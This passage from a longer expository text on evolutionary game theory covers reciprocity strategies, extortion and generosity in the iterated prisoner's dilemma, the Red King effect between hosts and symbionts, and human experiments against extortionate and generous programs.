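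*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) follows the resulting cycle in a population of 100 with four strategies: ALLD, ALLC, TFT and reverse TFT. A single TFT mutant replaces ALLD with probability 0.013, slightly more than the 0.01 for a neutral mutant. ALLC then easily replaces TFT, because one mistake can start a long series of retaliations between two TFT players. Defectors or reverse TFT players quickly exploit the unconditional cooperators.

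Mistakes break the tie between WSLS and ALLC in favor of WSLS. If one of two WSLS players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But a WSLS player who defects by mistake against an ALLC player receives the temptation payoff and keeps defecting. With rare mistakes and b = 3, c = 1, ALLC mutants among WSLS players earn only 0.5 while the residents earn 2, so ALLC cannot drift into the population. Defectors, however, can invade WSLS if b is less than 2c.

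A strategy can disappear from a finite population even when players' mistakes make it strictly stable. Hilbe and colleagues point out that a mutant may spread by chance despite an initial disadvantage, so cooperation still comes and goes. The amount of cooperation depends on how long periods of cooperation and defection last.

### The cycle between generosity and defection

In their study of adaptive dynamics, Hilbe and colleagues reduce each strategy that imposes a linear relation on payoffs to two numbers. The baseline payoff κ is what users of the strategy earn from each other. The slope s is how much the co-player's payoff rises when the player's own payoff rises by 1:

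π₂ − κ = s(π₁ − κ)

For extortioners and generous players, the slope s is 1/χ. For any reactive strategy in the donation game, κ = (b − c)q/(1 − r) and s = (br − c)/(b − cr), so the slope is positive exactly when r is above c/b.

| Strategy (b = 3, c = 1) | Baseline payoff κ | Slope s |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | −1/3 |
| Extortioner, χ = 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Generous, χ = 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| GTFT | 2 | 0 |
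| ALLC | 2 | −1/3 |

Suppose a mutant has the same slope as the residents but a slightly different baseline payoff κ′. Solving the two players' relations together shows that the mutant earns (κ + sκ′)/(1 + s) from the residents, while the residents earn κ from each other. The mutant's gain is

s(κ′ − κ)/(1 + s)

When the slope s is positive, mutants with a higher baseline payoff κ do better, so in an infinite population with small mutations κ climbs to b − c and the population becomes generous. When s is negative, mutants with a lower κ do better, so κ falls and the population ends up near ALLD. Selection doesn't act on the slope itself, because a mutant that differs only in slope earns exactly κ, the same as the residents. In a small population of size N, cooperation rises only if s exceeds 1/(N − 1), which corresponds to χ = N − 1.

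The population cycles because each of the two end states includes strategies with different slopes. Players with κ = b − c all earn the same against one another, so their slope can drift. If it drifts below zero, towards ALLC, the players become too altruistic, less cooperative mutants gain an advantage, and the population slides down to defection. Players with κ = 0 also earn the same against one another, so their slope can drift upwards from that of ALLD. When it passes zero, the players become extortioners, more cooperative mutants gain an advantage, and the population returns to generosity.

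Plotting p and q instead of κ and s gives a similar but not identical picture. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, derive equations for how small mutations change a reactive strategy. In the donation game they become

dp/dt = q(br − c) / ((1 − r)(1 − r²))

dq/dt = (1 − p)(br − c) / ((1 − r)(1 − r²))

Dividing one equation by the other shows that q² + (1 − p)² stays constant, so a population moves along an arc of a circle centred on TFT. A population of extortioners with χ = 2 starts at (5/7, 0), 2/7 from TFT, and moves along the arc to (1, 2/7), the generous strategy with the same χ.

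More demanding extortioners do not get that far. With b = 3 and c = 1, an arc that starts from an extortioner with χ above about 4.2 meets the line r = c/b before it reaches the right-hand edge. The population then stops among the equalizers, where selection for more cooperation vanishes. In Hilbe and colleagues' model, every infinite extortionate population becomes fully cooperative. The results differ because a small change in κ is not the same as a small change in p or q, so the outcome depends on which parameters mutation alters.

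Mandal and colleagues focus on a population whose payoffs depend on a shared renewable resource, which cooperation affects. Strategies and the resource can oscillate together indefinitely. The oscillations come from feedback between behaviour and payoffs, so they don't require drift among neutral strategies.

### Extortion as a way out of defection

Generous players cannot easily invade a population of defectors directly. With b = 3 and c = 1, a (1, 2/7) player loses 0.29 per round against each ALLD player, and (1, 2/7) players earn more than the defectors only if they make up more than 20% of the population. Extortioners and defectors both earn 0 when they meet, so extortioners can spread by drift. Once extortioners with χ = 2 make up more than 30% of the population, a single (1, 2/7) mutant earns more than the residents.

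In a knock-out experiment, Hilbe and colleagues barred all strategies close to extortion, and average payoffs fell. This happened because a population near ALLD has to pass through the extortioners before selection starts to favour cooperation, at least when mutations are small. Without them, the population stays at low payoffs for a very long time. Larger populations lose the most because they would otherwise stay cooperative for longest after escaping ALLD.

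Extortion is less important when mutants can differ greatly from the residents. A barely forgiving strategy such as (1, 0.01) gains an advantage over ALLD players once it makes up about 0.5% of the population, so about five such mutants in a population of 1,000 can start the return to cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues found that large mutations let populations escape from states where small mutations would leave them trapped, including some stable points of the adaptive dynamics.

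TFT can serve the same purpose, as it did in Hilbe and colleagues' earlier simulations with a few fixed strategies. A catalyst must avoid losing to defectors while rewarding cooperation enough to make it worthwhile. A reactive strategy does both if q = 0 and p > c/b, which holds for extortioners and TFT alike. Demanding a larger share does not help, and a higher χ slows the escape from defection because it leaves a smaller gain for the first cooperative mutants.

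### How long cooperation lasts

The cycle persists when mutants come from the whole strategy space, but its stages change in length. LaPorte and Nowak describe a standard model of this kind, which Lorens Imhof and Martin Nowak introduced in 2010. As in the ten-million-mutant test of extortioners, each mutant's strategy is drawn at random from that space, and the mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. According to Nowak, studies of the donation game, including Imhof and Nowak's, have often found high levels of cooperation only when the cost was small relative to the benefit.

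In 2026, Lesigang and colleagues used this process to see which equilibria reactive players reach in the donation game with a third, moderately cooperative move. They simulated a population of 100 through 100 million mutations. Full cooperation cost 1, while the moderate move cost 0.5 and gave the co-player a benefit of 2. When full cooperation gave a benefit only slightly above 2, populations most often settled on the moderate move. As the benefit of full cooperation rose towards 4, strategies that sustain it became the most common.

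Resistance to invasion explained only part of this shift. When the benefit of full cooperation was 3.5, mutants invaded the fully cooperative and the moderate equilibria about equally often, yet the fully cooperative ones were much more common because random mutation produced them more easily. The time a population spends at a strategy therefore depends on how often the strategy arises as well as how well it resists invasion, so a common strategy need not be unusually stable.

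Nowak's 2026 simulations show that cooperation can last far longer when mutations are frequent. Players used memory-one or memory-two strategies, which depend on the last one or two rounds. In each generation, players met randomly chosen partners. Each player then either switched to a random new strategy or compared payoffs with another player and possibly copied that player's strategy. To measure how cooperation rose and fell, Nowak counted a population as cooperative from when its average payoff rose above 90% of the maximum until it fell below 70%.

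In populations of 1,000 with strong selection, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating when fewer than 0.01% of players mutated per generation. At mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%, it cooperated nearly all the time. Above 5%, mutation overwhelmed selection, and payoffs stayed between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

Frequent mutation shortens the defecting periods in populations of any size because it supplies the TFT-like players who end them. In populations of 100, cooperative periods also became shorter as the mutation rate rose. In populations of 500 or 1,000, cooperative periods stayed the same length or grew longer, until the rate became too high.

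Nowak found that cooperation usually ended as the neutral-drift argument predicts, with reciprocators becoming too lenient. In a large population with frequent mutations, many strategies are present at once, and this diversity slows the drift towards ALLC. This is probably because there are always some defectors, against whom reciprocators do better than unconditional cooperators. If 1% of the population are ALLD players, someone who uses (1, 2/7) loses less to them than an ALLC player does and earns about 0.007 more per round. In a large population, even such a small advantage can outweigh chance.

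The effect is strong enough to sustain cooperation even when its benefit barely exceeds its cost. When the cost was about 95% of the benefit, the median payoff was 54% of the maximum in populations of 100, 97% in populations of 1,000 and 99% in populations of 10,000. Populations of 1,000 to 10,000 still reached high levels of cooperation when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit.

These results depend on which mutants appear, as García and van Veelen's argument would suggest. Nowak's mutants were especially likely to have response probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the most effective strategies lie. When mutants came evenly from the whole space, the populations reached the maximum payoff in far fewer games. In the successful populations, a changing mixture of strategies sustains cooperation, which can persist for very long periods although none of these strategies is an ESS.

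## What happens when two populations adapt at different speeds?

When the two players in every game come from separate populations, such as hosts and symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host) or buyers and sellers, extortioners do not meet each other. Suppose every host is an extortioner with χ = 2 and every symbiont always cooperates (ALLC). In the running example (b = 3 and c = 1), each host earns 16/7 per round. A mutant host that always cooperates earns only 2, so it cannot invade, although it could in a single population. Hilbe and colleagues point out that species membership works like the tags that Adami and Hintze proposed, except that cheaters cannot fake it.

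But separating the populations doesn't remove the extortioner's incentive to defect against cooperators. If the hosts keep adapting, they return less and less cooperation. Once p drops below c/b, the symbionts stop cooperating and the gains from extortion disappear. Hilbe and colleagues argue that a population can have lasting success through extortion only if it adapts much more slowly than its partners.

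### Slow hosts and fast symbionts

To test this, Hilbe and colleagues adapted Damore and Gore's 2011 model. Each of 40 hosts has its own group of 20 symbionts and plays a repeated donation game with each of them, with b = 3 and c = 1. Both species can use any memory-one strategy, and all players start with ALLC. Organisms with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and each newborn replaces a random member of its own species. A symbiont's offspring stays with the same host, while a newborn host acquires its symbionts from other hosts. In 5% of births, a mutation slightly changes one of the strategy's four cooperation probabilities.

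The relative evolutionary rate is the number of generations the symbionts go through for each host generation. At a rate of 1, both species moved towards ALLD and neither extorted the other. At a rate of 200, the symbionts gained at first by defecting against hosts who still cooperated. The hosts then evolved extortionate strategies, and the symbionts evolved to cooperate. The hosts ended up with more than 2 per round, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and the symbionts with close to 0. On average, the hosts' surplus was more than ten times the symbionts'.

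Hilbe and colleagues present these as typical runs, each lasting 2,000 host generations. We can't tell from two runs with such different rates how large the difference must be for extortion to evolve.

Frean and Abraham's *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (2004) explained why slowness helps, years before Press and Dyson described extortion. Its players choose degrees of cooperation instead of probabilities, but the payoffs follow the same formulas. Suppose a host changes so slowly that its symbionts have time to find their best reply. If the host's degree of reciprocity r is above c/b, the symbionts cooperate fully and the host earns b − cp. If r is below c/b, they defect and the host earns −cq, which is never positive. The host's best strategy therefore has q = 0 and p just above c/b. Frean and Abraham called such a player a miser, a name Hilbe and colleagues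 later adopted.

The table compares what a host earns before and after its symbionts adapt, again with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Host's strategy | Host's payoff while symbionts always cooperate | Host's payoff after symbionts adapt | Symbionts' payoff after they adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| TFT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extortioner, χ = 2 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| Extortioner, χ = 10 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.26 |
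| (0.3, 0) | 2.70 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLD | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours hosts that always defect (ALLD) if hosts reproduce before their symbionts adapt, but if the symbionts adapt first, it favours the most demanding extortionate strategy that still gives them an incentive to cooperate.

Frean and Abraham simulated 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each, all starting with random reactive strategies. They repeatedly compared two symbionts from the same host and replaced the lower earner with a slightly mutated copy of the other. Hosts competed in the same way, but the symbionts went through 25 generations for every host replaced. Each new host started with random symbionts, so it could not inherit cooperative ones. After about 20 host generations, the symbionts' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'. Occasionally a mutation took a host's r below c/b, its symbionts stopped cooperating, its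 payoff fell, and selection eliminated the host.

Extortion still evolved when the symbionts could not react to their host's behaviour. When neither side could react, both soon defected. Both also defected when each host responded to the average behaviour of its symbionts, because a symbiont that defects then saves the whole cost of cooperating but loses only a small part of what the host gives in return.

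The division becomes more unequal as the threshold c/b falls, because the host can return less and still keep its symbionts cooperating.

### The Red King effect

Biologists had mostly expected fast evolution to be an advantage. Hosts and parasites, for example, must each keep evolving to keep up with the other. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argued in *The Red King Effect* that in mutualisms, where both species gain from the relationship, the slower species is likely to receive the larger share of the benefits.

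*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) describes the game in terms of two species, each with generous and selfish members. The game is not a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what each type earns from a member of the other species.

| | Generous partner | Selfish partner |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |

An individual does better by being selfish when its partner is generous and generous when its partner is selfish, because two selfish partners produce nothing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. In each, one species is entirely selfish and earns 2, while the other is entirely generous and earns 1. How fast each species evolves affects which outcome they reach.

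If a share y of the other species is generous, a generous player earns 1 + 0.5y on average and a selfish player earns 2y. These are equal at y = 2/3. Selfishness therefore spreads in a species when more than two-thirds of its partners are generous, and generosity spreads when fewer are. The result depends on where the two species start:

- If both start above two-thirds, both become more selfish. The faster species falls below two-thirds first, which makes generosity pay for the slower one. The faster species ends up selfish.
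- If both start below two-thirds, both become more generous. The faster species passes two-thirds first, which makes selfishness pay for the slower one. The slower species ends up selfish.
- If they start on opposite sides, the species with fewer generous members ends up selfish, whatever the speeds.

If every combination of starting shares is equally likely, both species start below two-thirds in 4/9 of cases and above it in 1/9. When one species adapts vastly faster, the slower one therefore gets the better outcome from 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 of the starting points. In Gokhale and Traulsen's example, an eightfold difference in speed is enough for the slower species to get the better outcome from most starting points.

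The University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) reports Carl Bergstrom's explanation of the slower species' advantage, which uses the example of ants that protect caterpillars in exchange for food. When some ants evolve to look for better partners, caterpillars that offer more food gain an advantage. If the ants don't leave, they eventually evolve to accept less. The rate of evolution determines how long each side can hold out.

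### When the faster side wins

The Red King effect depends on the two-thirds threshold. If two generous partners earn k each instead of 1.5, the threshold becomes 1/(3 − k), which is above one-half only when k is above 1. When k is below 1, the two species are more likely to start in a race to become selfish, which the faster-adapting one usually wins.

Gokhale and Traulsen found that larger groups can also reverse the effect. In their 20-player version, everyone receives 2 if at least one player is generous, and the generous players split a cost of 1. Selfishness earns more once about 6% of the other species is generous, so both species become more selfish from almost any starting point. The table shows how often a vastly slower species gets the better outcome, calculated as before.

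| Game | Threshold | Starting points that favour the slower species |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, k = 1.5 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Two players, k = 0.5 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Twenty players | 0.063 | 6% |

*The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) shows that rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also shift the advantage from one population to the other.

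These models assume infinite populations, which stay at whichever stable outcome they reach. Finite populations can eventually move to the other outcome by chance. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, using two populations of 50 for most of their calculations. They examined separately what happens when one population adapts more slowly because of longer generations, fewer mutations, weaker selection or a smaller size.

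With k = 1.5, the slower population usually had the advantage after 50 generations, as Bergstrom and Lachmann's model predicts, unless it was slower only because of a lower mutation rate. After 50,000 generations, populations with weaker selection or fewer members were at a disadvantage. To move from one stable outcome to the other, one population must first switch to a strategy with a lower payoff. At k = 1.5, the easiest such switch is for the selfish population to become generous, which lowers its payoff only from 2 to 1.5. This switch happens by chance more often when selection is weak or the population is small, so such populations lose the selfish role more easily.

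With k = 0.5, both results reverse. The easiest switch is now for the generous population to become selfish. This lowers its payoff from 1 to 0 but can lead to the better outcome. Weaker selection therefore helps a population leave the generous role, and the slower population gains in the long run.

In populations of 100 at k = 1.5, raising one population's selection strength from 0.15 to just 0.16 increased the ratio of time spent in its preferred outcome to time spent in the other by 35%. When mutations were rare, generation times and mutation rates had almost no long-run effect, because a population that mutates more often both enters and leaves each outcome more often. In large populations under strong selection, switches between outcomes take so long that only the short-run results are likely to matter.

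Veller and colleagues also studied a purely antagonistic game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In that game, the population that adapted faster did better in the long run, whatever made it faster.

### Is extortion stable, or only long-lasting?

In Bergstrom and Lachmann's game, relative speed affects which of two stable outcomes the species reach. Once the slower species has become selfish and the faster one generous, neither gains by changing, even if their speeds later become equal. Gokhale and Traulsen note that the rates of evolution do not change the position or stability of the resting points. *From friend to foe and back* reports a similar result for hosts and partners whose relationship can shift between mutualism and antagonism. Relative speed changes only which starting points lead to each resting point.

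Extortion is different because extortioners facing unconditional cooperators would gain by switching to ALLD. Among reactive strategies in the donation game, no pair that includes an extortioner is an equilibrium. The only unequal equilibria are pairs in which both sides are equalizers, with r = c/b. For example, hosts using the Miser's strategy (1/3, 0) earn 2 from GTFT symbionts, who earn 0. Neither side gains or loses by switching, so drift can end the arrangement.

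Extortion nevertheless persisted in the simulations because each host had its own symbionts. Suppose a mutant ALLD host has symbionts that always cooperate at first and later switch to always defecting. The host earns 3 before the switch and 0 after it, while the extortioners around it earn 16/7 throughout. The mutant does better over its lifetime only if its symbionts cooperate for more than 16/21, or about 76%, of its life. With 200 symbiont generations per host generation, they are likely to stop much sooner. Selection then removes the mutant, as it did in Frean and Abraham's simulation.

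A speed difference alone does not provide this protection. If all hosts drew on one shared pool of symbionts, a rare ALLD host would hardly affect how the symbionts evolved, so it would keep earning 3 from them and its strategy would spread. Slower evolution among the hosts would only delay the loss of extortion.

*Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* also finds that selection among hosts can force symbionts to cooperate. In that model, symbionts cannot force their host to cooperate, because all the symbionts competing within a host cell share the same host, so none gains an advantage over the others by making it more generous.

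Veller and colleagues found that generation time hardly matters in the long run, but this result does not carry over to extortion. In their model, players don't react to each other's moves, and symbiont populations don't live inside individual hosts. Generation time matters for an extortionate host because its symbionts have to adapt while it is still alive.

Where each host has its own symbionts, extortion can therefore resist rare mutants, but only while the difference in speed lasts, and both simulations fix the speeds in advance. Bergstrom doubted that natural selection would favour slow evolution, and Veller and colleagues explain how the interests of a population and its members can conflict. Long generations might help a population, yet members who reproduce faster could still spread within it. A host that lives much longer than its microbes may keep its advantage anyway, since its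 lifespan depends on much more than this one relationship, but buyers and sellers have no such built-in difference in speed.

Genetic data don't settle whether slower species benefit in nature. *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms* notes that molecular evolution is typically fast in species that depend on symbiosis, but that the Red King models are highly simplified. Veller and colleagues add that the usual genetic measures mainly reflect mutation rates and generation times, and miss population size and the strength of selection, which had the largest long-run effects in their model.

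Frean and Abraham's main biological example is rhizobia, soil bacteria that supply legumes with nitrogen. These bacteria multiply readily in the soil, but most hardly reproduce inside the plants' root nodules. Frean and Abraham expect real hosts to be less miserly than the simulated ones. As a host approaches the limit p = c/b, its symbionts gain so little from cooperating that selection barely affects their behaviour, and the host's benefit becomes unreliable. Very miserly hosts may also support fewer symbionts.

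The simulated symbionts also cannot leave their hosts. If real symbionts can, hosts must offer them more, which favours hosts that make leaving harder. Frean and Abraham suggest that legumes may do this by walling rhizobia into their nodules, although the walls may simply help the plant absorb nitrogen.

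## What happens when the opponent refuses to give in?

An opponent that only tries to maximize its own payoff gives in to an extortioner because refusing would lower that payoff. But refusing lowers the extortioner's payoff even more, and people often refuse. Some simple fixed strategies also make extortion unprofitable, so an extortioner who adapts does best to stop demanding more than an equal share.

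### People against a program that extorts

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested how people respond to extortion in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. They had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds against a computer program, with payoffs of T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0 euro cents. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing against a program.

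Each student played against one of four fixed ZD strategies, two extortionate and two generous, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5 for each type. The best reply to all four was to cooperate in every round. The harsher extortioner defected in the first round. After that, it cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation, 54% of the time after exploiting the student, and never after the student had defected.

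The table gives average payoffs per round in cents. The students' payoffs follow from the linear relations that the programs impose.

| Program | Students | Program earned | Student earned (approx.) | Program's payoff if the student always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 16 | 19.2 | 13 | 37.3 |
| Extortionate, χ = 1.5 | 14 | 20.8 | 17 | 33.1 |
| Generous, χ = 1.5 | 14 | 23.5 | 26 | 30.0 |
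| Generous, χ = 3 | 16 | 23.7 | 28 | 30.0 |

The extortioners earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. Students cooperated in 68% of rounds with the generous programs and in only 34% with the extortioners. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortioners it rose from 30% to 40%, which could be due to chance. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program.

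A student who cooperated ten percentage points less with the harsher extortionate program lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard this refusal as costly punishment. More than half of the students reported that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

Simple reciprocity also explains much of the result. Over all rounds, students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. A player who used these two probabilities in a long game would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs, close to the actual figures. Students could therefore have resisted extortion just by responding in kind to a partner who often defected, without noticing that the overall split was unfair.

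In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspected that 60 rounds gave people too little time to learn, and that people respond differently to a machine. They assigned 256 students at Zhejiang University to eight conditions of 32. The students played either the χ = 3 extortioner or the χ = 3 generous program from the earlier experiment, for about 60 or 500 rounds. Half knew their opponent was a fixed computer program.

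| Rounds | Students knew it was a program | Which program earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 60 | No | Generous |

In the long games where students knew they faced a program, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3. Students cooperated about equally with the two programs, in 68% of rounds with the extortioner and 65% with the generous program. At equal rates of cooperation, an extortioner earns more because it defects more often in return. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, slightly more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation but less than the 3.73 it would have earned if students had always cooperated.

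When students didn't know they were playing a program, their cooperation with the extortioner fell during the 500-round games.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people care less about fairness and reciprocity when they deal with a machine, and need many rounds to learn how a randomizing opponent behaves. Students may also have seen no strategic reason to refuse. As Press and Dyson pointed out, refusing makes sense only if it might change the extortioner's behaviour, and a fixed program will not change. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because students who learned that the opponent was not a person also learned that it would not adapt.

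### When people do the extorting

A human extortioner can give in. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students in Kiel for 49 rounds of the game with the same payoffs in cents. In 15 pairs, neither player could win a bonus for outscoring the partner. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In the other 18 pairs, either player could win this bonus, which was worth more than the average player's payoffs from the whole game. In all three conditions, each player could also receive €5 if the pair earned more than 30 cents per round.

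| | No €10 bonus | €10 bonus for one player | €10 bonus for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a player cooperated | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Payoff per round, in cents | 23.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |

Becks and Milinski identified 19 players who behaved like extortioners in the two conditions that offered a €10 bonus. Their partners often defected in response, but the extortioners did not give in. They returned cooperation no more often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and those who were the only player in their pair able to win the bonus returned it less often. Because their partners resisted, the extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in pairs without the bonus. Extortion paid only because of the bonus. Ten of the 18 players who were the only one in their pair able to win it got far enough ahead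 to do so.

The evidence that these players were extortioners is limited. Becks and Milinski first selected players who had earned at least 10% more than their partners, then checked whether their payoffs fitted the pattern of extortion. They acknowledge that the behaviour was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. The bonus also changed the game by letting a player gain from hurting the partner. This gives extortion the kind of advantage it has in very small populations, where getting ahead of the only other player is enough.

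Extortion can also be profitable without a bonus if opponents lose more by refusing. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had 167 students play a 60-round game in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. In each group, one "double player" played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players". In 17 groups, the partners stayed the same. The other 29 groups had a third single player, who earned nothing while waiting. Every ten rounds, the double player could swap an active partner for the waiting player.

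A single player who always defects normally earns at least the mutual-defection payoff of 10 cents. A double player who can replace partners can reduce this to zero. Double players replaced 51% of the partners who cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer, and 17% of the others.

Hilbe and colleagues classified double players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners and the more cooperative partner earned more than the less cooperative one. Of the 29 double players with the replacement option, 13 met both criteria, compared with 1 of the 17 without it.

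| Groups with replacement | Double player cooperated | Single players cooperated | Double player earned | Single players earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an extortioner (13) | 37% | 59% | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| Without an extortioner (16) | 52% | 52% | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

The extortioners returned cooperation only 43% of the time, while their partners returned it 78% of the time. A few single players tried to resist, but the double players soon replaced most of them. People were classified by how they chose to play, so the five-cent advantage may partly reflect which groups were easier to exploit. More than half of the double players had the same power but did not extort.

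An opponent who refuses to give in can also lose out when both sides share a risk. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* studies subgroups that must jointly reach a target to avoid a loss. The elected representatives contributed less than their share and got the other subgroups to make up the difference. Anyone who refused risked the loss too.

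Extortion can be part of an equilibrium if opponents can see how much the extortioner cooperates over time. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, tested this in a trust game. The first player does best to cooperate if the second cooperates more than a quarter of the time, while the second is always tempted to defect. Extortion here means that the second player earns more than 4, the payoff from mutual cooperation.

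Players met a new partner each round. In one condition, first players saw only what the second player had done in the previous round. In the other, they saw how often the second player had cooperated in all earlier rounds. With this fuller record, first players can refuse anyone who cooperates less than some accepted rate, so a second player gains nothing by falling below that rate. First players can't tell from a single previous move whether someone cooperates three-quarters of the time or always.

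None of the 27 second players in the first condition earned more than 4 on average. In the second condition, 10 of 29 did so when they chose a move each round, and 17 of 29 when they submitted a strategy in advance. The most common submitted strategy was to cooperate 75% of the time. First players accepted this demand because they still gained, but their ability to refuse limited how much more second players could demand.

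### Making extortion unprofitable

Press and Dyson kept the extortioner fixed and let the opponent adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse the roles. The opponent keeps the same strategy, and the extortioner adjusts χ to raise its own payoff. Chen and Fu call the opponent's strategy unbending if, against every extortioner with χ above 1,

1. neither player's payoff depends on the extortioner's other free parameter, and
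2. the extortioner's payoff falls as χ rises.

The other parameter, α from the ZD conditions, sets how strongly the extortioner reacts to the last payoffs. Extortioners with the same χ but different α take the same share of the gains, but some may get more cooperation than others. The first condition ensures that an extortioner cannot make up for a loss by adjusting α.

Generous strategies are unbending. Suppose R = 3, P = 1 and the generous player has factor 2, so its shortfall from 3 is always twice the extortioner's. Writing π₁ for the extortioner's payoff and π₂ for the generous player's, the two players impose

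π₁ − 1 = χ(π₂ − 1)

3 − π₂ = 2(3 − π₁)

The second equation gives π₂ = 2π₁ − 3. Substituting this into the first gives

π₁ = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1)

which falls towards 2 as χ grows. The last column of the table shows what the same extortioner would earn from an unconditional cooperator if T = 5 and S = 0.

| χ | Extortioner earns | Generous player earns | Extortioner's payoff against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
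| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 19/9 ≈ 2.11 | 11/9 ≈ 1.22 | 3.94 |
| Limit as χ grows | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |

Each player imposes a straight line on a graph of the two payoffs, and the outcome is the point where the lines cross. Raising χ tilts the extortioner's line, which moves the crossing point down the generous player's line and lowers both payoffs.

Refusing to give in lowers a player's own payoff. At χ = 2, the generous player earns 1.67 but would earn 2.25 by always cooperating. That sacrifice is worthwhile only if the extortioner responds by lowering χ.

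If the extortioner does respond, the result is more stable than successful extortion. At χ = 1 both players earn 3 and neither can gain by changing strategy, whereas an extortioner who has turned its opponent into an unconditional cooperator can always gain by defecting.

### Which strategies are unbending

For reactive strategies in the donation game, the condition follows from the threshold c/b. An extortioner who returns cooperation with probability p meets a fixed player who uses (p₂, q₂), with r₂ = p₂ − q₂. Solving for the cooperation rates gives the extortioner's payoff as

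π₁ = (b − cp)q₂ / (1 − pr₂)

Lowering χ means raising p, and this formula rises with p exactly when q₂ is above 0 and r₂ is above c/b. An extortioner therefore earns more by demanding less from a fixed player that sometimes forgives defection and reciprocates strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. With b = 3 and c = 1, an extortioner earns 0.71 from a (0.8, 0.2) player at χ = 5, 0.80 at χ = 2 and 1 at χ = 1. ALLC players have r₂ = 0, so demanding more from them raises the extortioner's payoff.

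The students in the 2014 experiment behaved on average close to (0.81, 0.22), which would be unbending in any donation game with b/c above about 1.7. They played a different game, but the harsher extortioner still earned slightly less from them than the milder one.

Among memory-one strategies, Chen and Fu find four classes, A to D:

- Class A players always cooperate after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting the co-player. They must forgive being exploited fairly often and restart cooperation after mutual defection fairly rarely. PSO Gambler, the computer-optimised strategy described earlier, belongs here. It cooperates 52% of the time after being exploited and 12% of the time after mutual defection.
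- Class B players always defect after a round in which one player exploited the other. They are unbending only if T + S is below 2P.
- Class C players use the same chance of cooperating after every outcome except mutual defection.
- Class D consists of the ZD strategies that make the two payoffs rise together and whose users earn more than P from each other. It includes all the generous strategies.

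WSLS is unbending only when T + S is below 2P, so it is not unbending in the donation game.

An unbending strategy can still be unfair to some opponents. A (0.8, 0.2) player makes extortioners lower χ, but it earns 2.2 against an unconditional cooperator, which earns 1.4. This inequality matters when the adapting player can change more than χ.

### Steering a learner towards cooperation

In their paper on steering control, Chen and Fu study the donation game between a fixed player and a learner who can use any reactive strategy. Against a class D player, raising p or q never lowers the learner's payoff, so the learner ends up always cooperating after the fixed player cooperates. If the fixed player is generous, both players then cooperate in every round and the learner's q no longer matters. Against any other class D player, the learner goes on to ALLC, and the fixed player gets the larger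 share.

Class A players can fail to steer a learner because some of them can also make ALLD attractive. Let y be the chance that a class A player cooperates after being exploited, and z the chance that it cooperates after mutual defection. A learner that always returns cooperation earns b − c, and one that always defects earns bz/(1 − y + z). Returning cooperation therefore pays at least as well if

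z ≤ (b − c)(1 − y)/c

Every class A strategy rewards cooperation at least as much as permanent defection if b/c is at least the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.62. This threshold comes from the condition (b/c)² ≥ b/c + 1. When b/c is lower, some class A strategies reward permanent defection more.

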